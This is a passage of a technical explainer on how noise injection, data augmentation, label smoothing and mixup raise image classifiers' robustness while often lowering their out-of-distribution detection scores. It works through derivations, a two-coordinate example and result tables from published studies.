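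$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+\delta)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Training on pictures with added Gaussian noise is therefore roughly the same as training on clean pictures with a penalty on the curvature of the loss. If the loss near a picture behaves like $3x^2$ in one pixel value and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.03. If it behaves like $0.5x^2$, which curves less, the penalty is 0.005.

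Impulse noise replaces each pixel value, with probability $p$, by 0 or 1 at random. The average change to a pixel value is then $p(\tfrac12 - x_i)$, and the average squared change is $p(\tfrac12 - x_i + x_i^2)$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+\delta)] \approx L(x) + p\sum_i \left(\tfrac12 - x_i\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} + \frac{p}{2}\sum_i \left(\tfrac12 - x_i + x_i^2\right)\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

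A gradient term remains in the expansion because impulse noise pulls pixels towards mid-grey on average. A white pixel moves by $-0.5p$ and a mid-grey one by 0. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, derive both results and interpret the gradient term as a penalty on sensitivity that is strongest for high-contrast pixels. The formula does not fully support this interpretation. The term can be negative, and they link it to the size of the gradient only through an upper bound, so training can lower the term without making the gradient smaller. The expansion is also rough at the noise levels they use, because it leaves out terms that grow with $p^2$ and they replace up to 65% of the pixel values.

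### From curvature to sensitivity

The formula for Gaussian noise penalises the curvature of the loss, but detection depends on how the network's outputs respond to the picture. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, connected the two. For a single output $y$ with target $t$ and the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, differentiating twice gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2} = \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (y-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}$$

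The first part is the squared sensitivity of the output, which is never negative. The second part can have either sign, so in principle a network could lower its loss without limit by making it very negative. Bishop showed that this part drops out at the minimum. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the best output for each input is the average target for that input, apart from a correction of order $\sigma^2$. The difference $y - t$ then averages to about zero, and the remaining penalty is

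$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where $k$ runs over the outputs. Bishop's result may seem to contradict the finding that Gaussian noise adds no gradient term. The two statements concern different gradients. The gradient of the loss averages out, while the squared gradient of the outputs is part of the loss's curvature and stays.

With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, Bishop's penalty for a binary output $y$ divides each squared sensitivity of $y$ by $y(1-y)$. In terms of the logit $f$, the penalty is $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y(1-y)\sum_i(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$. The factor $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%, so noise training limits the logit's sensitivity mostly on images that the network classifies with low confidence.

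Training with Gaussian noise penalises sensitivity equally in every direction of pixel space. The ordinary loss offsets this penalty in directions that help tell the known classes apart, but not in directions that matter only for new classes.

### The gain in accuracy

Noise training improves accuracy on damaged pictures. Wiemann and colleagues trained with one noisy pass through the data after every five clean ones. They also rescaled the noisy updates, which would otherwise vary greatly in size, to 0.4 times the size of the most recent clean ones. They started from pretrained ImageNet networks and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

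| Network | Noise in training | Clean error | Mean corruption error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 25.8 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | 25.5 | 88.2 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 | impulse | 25.1 | 87.3 | 61.8 |
| Vision transformer | none | 20.1 | 69.5 | 55.9 |
| Vision transformer | Gaussian | 19.5 | 66.1 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer | impulse | 20.0 | 67.7 | 54.7 |

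Impulse noise works better for the ResNet and Gaussian noise for the transformer. Impulse noise also lowered the ResNet's error from 88.1 to 86.2 on ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise, such as blur and fog.

Training with stronger noise eventually lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-100, raising the rescaling factor for Gaussian noise from 0.4 to 2.0 lowered the corruption error from 47.5 to 43.5 but raised the clean error from 24.9 to 26.9. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) describes the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, where adding noise to as few as 5% of the training images substantially reduced the loss on noisy test images, but very strong noise ($\sigma = 0.5$) raised the loss on clean ones.

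*Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019) illustrates how a classifier's confidence falls as Gaussian noise grows, and how training on noisy copies of images slows that fall. This should help a detector accept noisy pictures of known classes.

None of these experiments measures detection. The "OOD performance" in the title of the interleaved-noise paper is accuracy on ImageNet-R, whose images all show known classes. Wiemann and colleagues do not test whether their networks became better or worse at rejecting images of unknown classes.

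### An example with two coordinates

A very small classifier shows how detection could suffer. Suppose each input has two coordinates, perhaps one for an animal's outline and one for the fine texture of its coat. There are two known classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Inputs of class $y$ lie around the point $(y, y)$, with random variation of standard deviation 0.25 in each coordinate. Two kinds of new class have the same variation:

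- Near-OOD inputs lie around $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$. They have the outline of a known class but lack its texture.
- Far-OOD inputs lie around $(0, 0)$ and have neither.

The classifier has two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$. It predicts the sign of $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and uses $|w \cdot x|$ as its familiarity score. At test time, noise of standard deviation 2 corrupts the second coordinate of some ID inputs.

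With $w = (1, 1)$, the calculation runs as follows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

1. For a clean input of class $+1$, $w \cdot x$ has mean 2 and standard deviation $0.25\sqrt{2} \approx 0.354$.
2. Noise raises that standard deviation to $\sqrt{0.354^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.03$. The sign is right with probability $\Phi(2/2.03)$, so noisy accuracy is 84%.
3. Near-OOD inputs score about 1, with the same standard deviation of 0.354. The difference between a clean ID score and a near-OOD score has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2) \approx 0.98$.

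With $w = (1, 0)$, the classifier ignores the second coordinate. Class $+1$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25 with or without the noise, so noisy accuracy is $\Phi(4)$, or almost 100%. But near-OOD inputs now have the same score distribution as known ones, so the AUROC is 0.50.

| Weights | Noisy accuracy | Clean ID against near-OOD | Noisy ID against near-OOD | Noisy ID against far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
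| $(1, 1)$ | 84% | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| $(1, 0.25)$ | 99% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The near-OOD columns show that the detector stops working when the weights change from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. A researcher who tested only noisy accuracy and far-OOD detection would miss this and call the change a success on both counts. Intermediate weights bring noisy accuracy to 99%, and gaining the last point of accuracy lowers clean near-OOD AUROC by another 0.25.

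Training with noise would lead to weights like these, because the best linear classifier for data of this kind weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. Training noise of standard deviation 0.43 on the second coordinate gives weights proportional to $(1, 0.25)$, and noise of standard deviation 2 gives roughly $(1, 0.015)$.

The regulariser harms detection by reducing the classifier's sensitivity in one direction more than the other. Halving both weights to $(0.5, 0.5)$ halves the classifier's overall sensitivity, but it shrinks every score in the same proportion, so the AUROC doesn't change. Depending on where the new class lies, the same regulariser can ruin detection or improve it. For a new class around $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$, which has the texture of a known class but not its outline, moving the weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ raises clean AUROC from 0.98 to 0.995.

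### Feature collapse

In a deep network, the corresponding failure is feature collapse, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes as the network mapping OOD inputs into regions of feature space that belong to known classes. A detector that measures distance in feature space, such as KNN or the Mahalanobis score, cannot then separate these inputs from in-distribution ones. The classifier with $w = (1, 0)$ is an extreme case, because it gives the same output to any two inputs that differ only in the second coordinate.

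The usual remedy is to limit sensitivity from below as well as from above. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector for input $x$, a bi-Lipschitz constraint requires, for every pair of inputs,

$$K_L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; K_U\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

The upper limit $K_U$ keeps small changes in the picture from causing large changes in the features, as robustness to noise requires. The lower limit $K_L$ keeps the features of different inputs apart. Two methods from 2020 made this approach well known: DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, and SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), by Jeremiah Liu and colleagues.

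SNGP gets both limits by adding each layer's input to its output (a residual connection) and capping how much the layer can stretch distances. If a layer $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, then $x + g(x)$ changes any distance by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. The guarantee weakens with depth, so with $c = 0.5$, ten such layers guarantee only that two inputs stay at least about a thousandth of their original distance apart.

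Two-sided limits help less in experiments than the theory suggests. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that they reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. They improved detection on simple tasks but not significantly on more complex ones. One suggested reason is that features that don't help separate the known classes may introduce spurious correlations.

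*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the constraint depends on a fixed measure of distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Spectral normalisation, the usual way of capping the layers, uses the straight-line distance between pixel values. By that measure, adding grain can change a picture as much as changing its subject does, so a lower limit that keeps the tapir away from the horse also keeps the grainy dog away from the clean one.

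The two-coordinate example has the same problem. A detector that uses both coordinates and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class average separates clean ID inputs from near-OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.99, whatever the classifier's weights. But the near-OOD inputs centre on points at distance 1 from a class average, and about six in ten of the noisy ID inputs lie farther away than that. The detector therefore keeps the information about new classes but rejects many noisy inputs from known classes.

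*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects to small Lipschitz constants altogether. It uses a standard theorem for a function $f$ of Gaussian inputs with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\tau$, then

$$P\bigl(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x)| \ge t\bigr) \le 2\,e^{-t^2/(2\tau^2\sigma^2)}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $t = 2$, the bound is 0.27 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.0007 for $\tau = 0.5$. Outputs concentrate around their average as $\tau$ falls, and the paper concludes that feature collapse gets worse. The theorem does not prove this. Halving both weights in the example also concentrates the outputs but leaves detection unchanged. Concentration lowers a rank-based score such as AUROC only if the gap between known and new classes shrinks faster than the spread within each class.

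Experiments show that noise training improves accuracy on damaged pictures, and Bishop's derivation shows that small noise penalises the sensitivity of the outputs. The claim that a real network also loses sensitivity to the features that mark new classes is an inference from the example and from work on feature collapse. The noise-injection studies above do not test this claim, so the best available checks come from experiments on related regularisers.

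### What OpenOOD's augmentation results show

Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet classifiers trained with several kinds of data augmentation, using the same detectors on each. Five of the augmentations change only the pictures. StyleAugment redraws them in the styles of paintings, RandAugment applies random standard edits, and AugMix blends several edited copies of the same picture. DeepAugment passes pictures through image-processing networks with distorted weights, and PixMix mixes them with fractals and similar patterns. (A sixth, RegMixup, also blends the labels.)

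In the full-spectrum test, all five raise accuracy. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors.

| Training | Accuracy | MSP, near | MSP, far | GradNorm, near | GradNorm, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.35 | 60.79 | 72.32 | 62.70 | 83.49 |
| StyleAugment | 55.44 | 62.09 | 74.37 | 65.27 | 81.62 |
| RandAugment | 55.57 | 61.36 | 72.07 | 63.27 | 76.08 |
| PixMix | 57.27 | 62.51 | 73.47 | 61.07 | 70.00 |
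| AugMix | 57.46 | 63.14 | 74.62 | 67.10 | 81.29 |
| DeepAugment | 57.82 | 63.51 | 75.40 | 65.66 | 76.27 |

A network can become more accurate on shifted pictures while one of its detectors gets worse. DeepAugment, for example, raises accuracy by about 3.5 points and GradNorm's near-OOD AUROC by about 3, but lowers GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC by more than 7. All five augmentations lower that far-OOD score.

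The same thing happens on clean pictures. The next table uses the standard test and the ASH detector.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASH, near | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.18 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 78.21 | 94.90 |
| DeepAugment | 76.77 | 79.14 | 93.90 |
| RandAugment | 76.90 | 79.81 | 95.01 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 78.92 | 92.17 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 82.16 | 96.05 |

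PixMix improves accuracy by more than a point but almost doubles the share of wrongly ordered far-OOD pairs, from 4.3% to 7.8%. AugMix improves accuracy and both detection scores, and its near-OOD AUROC of 82.16% is the highest in the benchmark.

These results only partly fit the two-coordinate example, which predicts that near-OOD detection gets worse first. In the tables, near-OOD detection mostly improves and far-OOD detection gets worse. One possible explanation is that the direction training suppresses need not be the one that distinguishes near-OOD inputs. Far-OOD sets such as Textures may stand out mainly through surface patterns, which augmentation trains the network to ignore, while near-OOD sets may differ more in object shape. This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues did not measure which features each network uses. They say that the full-spectrum far-OOD results need further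 study.

MSP's results are harder to explain by feature collapse. DeepAugment raises MSP's full-spectrum far-OOD AUROC by 3 points while lowering GradNorm's by 7 on the same network, so the network has not lost all the information that separates far-OOD pictures from known ones. GradNorm's lead over MSP shrinks from 11 points on the standard network to less than 1 after DeepAugment, which suggests that the augmentation disturbs something specific to GradNorm. ASH and other detectors tailored to standard training could score worse for the same reason.

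Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for the gains. Networks often rely on features that correlate with a label without being part of its meaning, such as high-frequency patterns, and OOD images can activate these features too. Augmentation may push the network towards features of the object itself, so that it responds less to unfamiliar images. In the example, this corresponds to the new class around $(0, \pm 1)$, for which ignoring the second coordinate helps detection. AugMix fits this explanation better than it fits the collapse account.

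The tables are a limited test of noise training because none of the five augmentations simply adds random noise to the pictures, and few of the full-spectrum pictures are grainy. Without repeated runs, the small changes can't be distinguished from chance, although a fall of 7 or 13 points is unlikely to be chance.

### Varying the strength of a regulariser

A better test would vary the strength of one regulariser and measure both accuracy on noisy inputs and detection. *Out of Distribution Detection, Generalization, and Robustness Triangle with Maximum Probability Theorem* (Marvasti, Marvasti and Bagci, 2022) does this with 1,080 small networks, 360 each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Its regulariser discourages the network from giving very high scores to any combination of image and label. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the regulariser's strength, and $\alpha = 1$ amounts to ordinary training.

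Marvasti and colleagues measured robustness by adding uniform noise to the test images at ten levels and averaging the accuracy. They measured detection by averaging the AUROC over six OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. Accuracy under noise rose with $\alpha$. AUROC fell at large values of $\alpha$, although they still report that the regulariser improves detection overall compared with ordinary training. They had expected the fall. As $\alpha$ grows beyond 2, the distribution that the network assigns to its inputs moves towards a uniform one, which makes OOD inputs score much like ID inputs.

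This is the closest match among these studies to the two-coordinate example, in which more regularisation improves accuracy under noise but worsens detection. However, the networks had 12 layers and little tuning, and the best reached only 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Marvasti and colleagues also counted networks that failed to train as having an accuracy and AUROC of zero in their summary averages. Since the regulariser made training more stable, this would exaggerate its benefits. It would not explain the fall in AUROC at large $\alpha$, because fewer failures should raise the average.

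The choice of OOD sets may explain part of the drop in detection scores. One of the six is STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. A network that recognises known classes in unfamiliar pictures should accept most STL-10 images as in-distribution, but the test counts this as a mistake.

A second series of networks used adversarial training of increasing strength. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, note that the simplest form of this training resembles a penalty on input gradients. In the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, average AUROC is 88.90% for the network trained without adversarial alterations and 79.85% for one trained with medium ones. Clean accuracy also falls, from 75.90% to 62.86%, which could explain some of the loss. But given the study's 10-point AUROC gap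 between correctly and incorrectly classified pictures, the 13-point fall in accuracy would by itself lower AUROC by only about 1.3 points, compared with the observed 9. The study attributes the pattern partly to narrower margins between the logits. Its results support the link between lower sensitivity and worse detection, but it did not measure accuracy under random noise, so it does not show how much robustness to such noise the networks gained.

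### A regulariser that seems to improve both

Yang and colleagues report the opposite result. Their regulariser adds to the loss the size of the gradient

$$\nabla_x \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The quantity inside the gradient is the energy score at temperature 1, so the regulariser trains the network so that its energy score changes little when the picture changes. If the account above is right, this should make detection worse.

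The regulariser improved robustness, mostly against adversarial alterations. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 kept its clean accuracy of 58.62%, while its accuracy under medium-strength alterations rose from 11.54% to 26.76%. Yang and colleagues then tested detection with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using either the logit of a single class or all the logits. The table compares the standard network with the faster of the two versions of the regulariser.

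| Training | CIFAR-100, one logit | SVHN, one logit | CIFAR-100, all logits | SVHN, all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.218 | 0.163 | 0.511 | 0.531 |
| Regularised | 0.378 | 0.470 | 0.510 | 0.590 |

They conclude that the regulariser significantly improves detection, and three of the four AUROCs rise. But the single-logit values are all below 0.5, so the detector ranks most pairs of in-distribution and OOD inputs the wrong way round. An AUROC of 0.163 is a strong signal with the wrong sign, since reversing the score would give 0.837. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test, by contrast, the maximum logit score reached an AUROC of 87.52% on the near-OOD sets.

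If the sign of the score was reversed in these tests, the regulariser moved detection towards chance, with AUROC falling from 0.782 to 0.622 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.837 to 0.530 on SVHN, as the collapse account predicts. If the sign was correct, the standard network was an unusually bad detector, and the regularised one was still worse than guessing. The results with all the logits don't show whether the sign was reversed, because they are close to chance with or without the regulariser.

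## Why do label smoothing and mixup lower detection scores?

Unlike noise injection, which changes only the images, label smoothing and mixup change the training labels. Both usually make a classifier slightly more accurate, but they also reduce its largest logit, and they reduce it more for images of known classes than for images of new ones. This makes it harder to separate the two groups using the logits.

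### Training towards softer labels

Ordinary training gives each picture a target $y$ that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing mixes this target with a uniform one:

$$y^{LS} = (1-\beta)\,y + \beta u$$

Here $u$ is $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes, and $\beta$, usually 0.1, sets the strength of the smoothing. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the target for a picture of a dog becomes 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for each other class.

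Engineers use label smoothing to curb overfitting and overconfidence. With the ordinary target, the loss keeps falling as the dog logit grows, so training keeps raising that logit even on pictures the network already classifies correctly. With the smoothed target, the loss is lowest when the dog logit is $\log(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$ above the others, and training reduces any larger gap.

Mixup blends two training pictures, $x$ and $x'$, and blends their labels in the same proportions:

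$$x^{mix} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda x', \qquad y^{mix} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda y'$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, a dog picture blended with a cat picture has a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". Training draws $\lambda$ at random from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. A small $\alpha$, such as 0.2, mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so one of the two pictures is faint. A large $\alpha$ gives values near 0.5. CutMix also blends the labels of the two pictures it combines. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) concludes that mixup implicitly performs label smoothing because it blends labels.

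### A recipe that raised accuracy and lowered AUROC

PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes a second ResNet-50 training recipe for TorchVision, a widely used library of image models. The recipe raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.9%. Label smoothing added 0.32 points, mixup 0.12 and CutMix 0.28, together about 15% of the gain. Longer training added 1.8 points. This breakdown is approximate because each figure depends on the order in which the engineers added the ingredients.

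Xiong, Xu and Yao tested both versions on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*. With the maximum logit score, average AUROC fell 10.2 points, from 83.02% to 72.84% (the 12% decrease they report is relative). With the energy score it fell to 52.88%, barely better than guessing, while with KNN it fell by less than a point. Most other architectures in the library showed a similar fall in AUROC with the maximum logit score. *One Model, Many Behaviors* also reports a low average AUROC for the same recipe.

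To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet-200, adding one component at a time to the old training recipe and averaging three runs. The results are in the supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025). Each AUROC below is the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD scores.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, KNN |
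|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| + label smoothing | 86.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| + mixup only | 87.1 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| + CutMix only | 86.3 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| + mixup and CutMix | 86.9 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| + random erasing | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| + TrivialAugment | 87.0 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| + adjusted weight decay | 86.4 | 87.2 | 85.7 |
| + averaged weights | 86.4 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| + longer training | 87.0 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
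| Full new recipe | 88.1 | 82.0 | 86.6 |

Random erasing blanks out part of a picture, and TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen edit, such as a change of brightness. Neither changes the labels or moves the maximum logit's AUROC by more than about a quarter of a point, whereas label smoothing lowers it by 3 points. KNN's AUROC changes by at most about 1 point, except with CutMix alone, which lowers it by 1.4 points.

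Xiong and colleagues blame "mixup" in their main text, but they use the word for mixup and CutMix together. In this experiment, plain mixup lowers the detection score by only half a point, while CutMix lowers it by 4.6. Part of the difference comes from mixing strength, since the recipe uses $\alpha = 0.2$ for mixup and $\alpha = 1$ for CutMix. With $\alpha = 1$ for both, AUROC is 84.70% for mixup and 82.45% for CutMix.

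Most of the drop in AUROC from label smoothing occurs even with light smoothing. AUROC was 84.00% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 84.72% at $\beta = 0.5$. It fell further only at the extreme value of $\beta = 0.95$, to 81.30%, where accuracy also fell, to 75.30%.

The other ingredients can raise or lower detection scores, depending on the ingredient and the detector. On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment raised the maximum logit's near-OOD AUROC from 87.52% to 92.15%, while label smoothing lowered it to 82.13%. Mixup with CutMix lowered the maximum logit's AUROC to 84.39% but raised KNN's from 90.64% to 91.58%.

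### Why the largest logit shrinks

Xiong and colleagues explain the fall in two propositions. The first compares one step of training with and without the softer labels. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target. A training step therefore raises the logit of the correct class roughly in proportion to the target minus the probability $p$. That is $1 - p$ with an ordinary label and $1 - \beta + \beta/K - p$ with a smoothed one, so smoothing reduces the push by

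$$\beta\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class by 0.09, from 1 to 0.91. If the correct class is "dog" and the network gives it a probability of 0.80, the push on the dog logit falls from 0.20 to 0.11. At a probability of 0.95, the push falls from 0.05 to −0.04, so training lowers the dog logit.

For mixup, the proof uses an approximation of the loss and arrives at a reduction of

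$$\sum_{k \neq i} p_k\left\{1 + p_i \log\frac{p_k}{p_i}\right\}$$

where $i$ is the class with the largest logit. Xiong and colleagues state that this is never negative, but it can be when the network is very confident. For a picture with logits 9, 4 and 1, it comes to about −0.03. A more direct argument leads to the same conclusion without the formula. A network that sees a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of 0.7 for "dog", so training lowers the dog logit whenever the network is surer than that.

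The measurements are stronger evidence than the proof. On ImageNet-200, label smoothing and mixup clearly reduced the largest logit, while random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed it.

### When smaller logits change the ranking

Lowering every score by the same amount does not change their ranking, so smaller logits alone do not lower AUROC. The second proposition gives a condition under which the ranking gets worse.

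Let $s_{ID}$ and $s_{OOD}$ be the largest logits of a known and a new picture, and suppose the softer labels cut them by fractions $r_{ID}$ and $r_{OOD}$. After the cuts, the AUROC is the probability that

$$\frac{1-r_{ID}}{1-r_{OOD}}\; s_{ID} \;\geq\; s_{OOD}$$

If $r_{ID}$ is larger than $r_{OOD}$, the fraction on the left is below 1. This affects the ranking in the same way as shrinking only the known pictures' scores, so the AUROC can fall or stay level but cannot rise, provided those scores are not negative. Xiong and colleagues found that this condition held on ImageNet-200.

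Suppose the largest logit is 20 for an image of a dog and 15 for an image of a tapir. If the dog's logit falls by 40% and the tapir's by 15%, they become 12 and 12.75, so the tapir now looks more familiar. If both fall by 40%, they become 12 and 9, and the order stays the same.

On ImageNet-200, label smoothing and mixup reduced the logits of known pictures by a larger fraction than those of OOD pictures. However, the proof treats each reduction as a constant. Xiong and colleagues extend it to reductions that vary from picture to picture, but only if the smallest reduction among the known pictures exceeds the largest among the OOD pictures. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition, so the proposition doesn't guarantee a fall in AUROC, although the experiments support the tendency it describes.

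### Why known pictures lose more

Neither proposition explains why the cut should be larger for known pictures. One clue comes from failure detection, where Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing consistently made it harder to reject a classifier's mistakes across a range of large tasks and architectures (*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*). Their gradient analysis shows that smoothing suppresses the largest logit more when the prediction is likely to be correct than when it is likely to be wrong.

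The formula above gives the same result. Smoothing lowers the top class's target from 1 to $1 - \beta + \beta/K$ if that class is correct, and raises it from 0 to $\beta/K$ if it is wrong, which pushes the mistaken logit up slightly. A picture from a new class, such as a tapir that the network partly recognises as a horse, may behave like a picture that the network is likely to get wrong, so its top logit may fall less than that of a clear picture of a horse. This is an extrapolation, since Xia and colleagues studied only the classifier's mistakes.

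Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, offered an earlier explanation. They started from outlier exposure, a method that trains on extra OOD pictures and teaches the network to give them a uniform prediction. The loss for label smoothing splits into two parts:

$$(1-\beta)\,H(y, p) + \beta\,H(u, p)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between a target and the prediction $p$. The second part is the term that outlier exposure applies to outliers. Label smoothing applies it to the known pictures, and so teaches the network to treat them a little like outliers. *AOE* (2026) shows for outlier exposure that training towards a uniform target contracts the differences between logits. That is useful on outliers and unhelpful on the pictures that a detector should accept.

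Lee and Cheon trained wide residual networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different smoothing strengths. Label smoothing lowered AUROC at every strength, and stronger smoothing lowered it further. Xiong and colleagues got nearly flat results for strengths between 0.1 and 0.5, perhaps because they used different networks and datasets. Vaze and colleagues improved their detection scores with a set of changes that included label smoothing, but they didn't test it separately, so its own effect may have been negative.

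Lee and Cheon's second experiment suggests that soft labels do harm when they spread probability uniformly, and not merely because they are soft. In knowledge distillation, a student network trains towards the predictions of a trained teacher network, which are also soft labels. When the teacher had gone through outlier exposure, the student detected new classes about as well, although it had seen only pictures of known classes. With CIFAR-10 networks, the teacher's AUROC on house numbers was 94.19% and the student's was 94.50%. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had lowered the teacher's accuracy from 76.63% to 75.58%, and the student reached 76.80%. The near-perfect scores on Tiny ImageNet are weak evidence, because the teacher had trained on that dataset as its outliers.

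*Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2022) gives a similar reason. Label smoothing lowers confidence on in-distribution images but does not constrain it on OOD images, so the confidence gap between the two narrows.

### Accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures

Accuracy depends only on how the logits for each image compare with one another, so smaller logits need not change any prediction, and smoothing can raise accuracy by reducing overfitting. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing draws the features of each class into tight clusters. The logits lose information about how the classes resemble one another, but that information isn't needed to classify images from known classes.

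Label smoothing does little for accuracy on corrupted images. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with and without it on top of TrivialAugment, using five runs each and averaging accuracy over 19 types of corruption at five severities.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary labels | Clean, smoothed | Corrupted, ordinary labels | Corrupted, smoothed |
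|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.62 | 96.66 | 87.12 | 86.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.20 | 80.30 | 62.55 | 63.31 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.44 | 65.52 | 31.02 | 32.56 |

None of these differences is larger than the combined spread of the runs. Siedel and colleagues also tried smoothing labels more for more distorted training images. A mild version changed little, but a strong one lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images to 60.01%. They suggest that very uncertain labels on distorted images keep the network from learning to ignore the distortion.

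Unlike label smoothing, mixup changes the images as well as the labels. *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured both accuracy on corrupted images and out-of-distribution detection for the same wide residual networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds.

| Measure | Standard | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 96.14 | 97.01 | 97.46 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | 76.60 | 81.68 | 83.13 |
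| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 89.63 |
| AUROC, SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 96.72 |
| AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 90.19 |

Mixup raises accuracy on corrupted images by 5 points but lowers AUROC on all three OOD sets, including a drop of 8.5 points on SVHN. Anyone who compared only the two accuracy rows would choose mixup over standard training.

### RegMixup

Pinto and colleagues attribute mixup's lower detection scores to training almost entirely on blended pictures. The network learns to spread its probability over several classes whatever the input, so its predictions have high entropy for both known and new kinds of pictures. Entropy, which they use as their detection score, measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. They tested this explanation on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes, making 20 blends of each pair that ranged from all of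 one picture to all of the other. The standard network's predictions were confident across the whole range, while the mixup network's were uncertain across almost all of it.

Their method, RegMixup, adds the ordinary loss on a clean picture to the mixup loss on a blended one:

$$H(y, p(x)) + \eta\,H(y^{mix}, p(x^{mix}))$$

RegMixup sets $\eta = 1$. Because the network also trains on clean pictures, it can train on much heavier blends, and the best $\alpha$ rose from about 0.2 to 10 or 20. Most blends are then close to half and half and resemble pictures of no known class. In the blending test, RegMixup was confident when a blend was mostly one picture and unsure in between, which is roughly what a detector needs.

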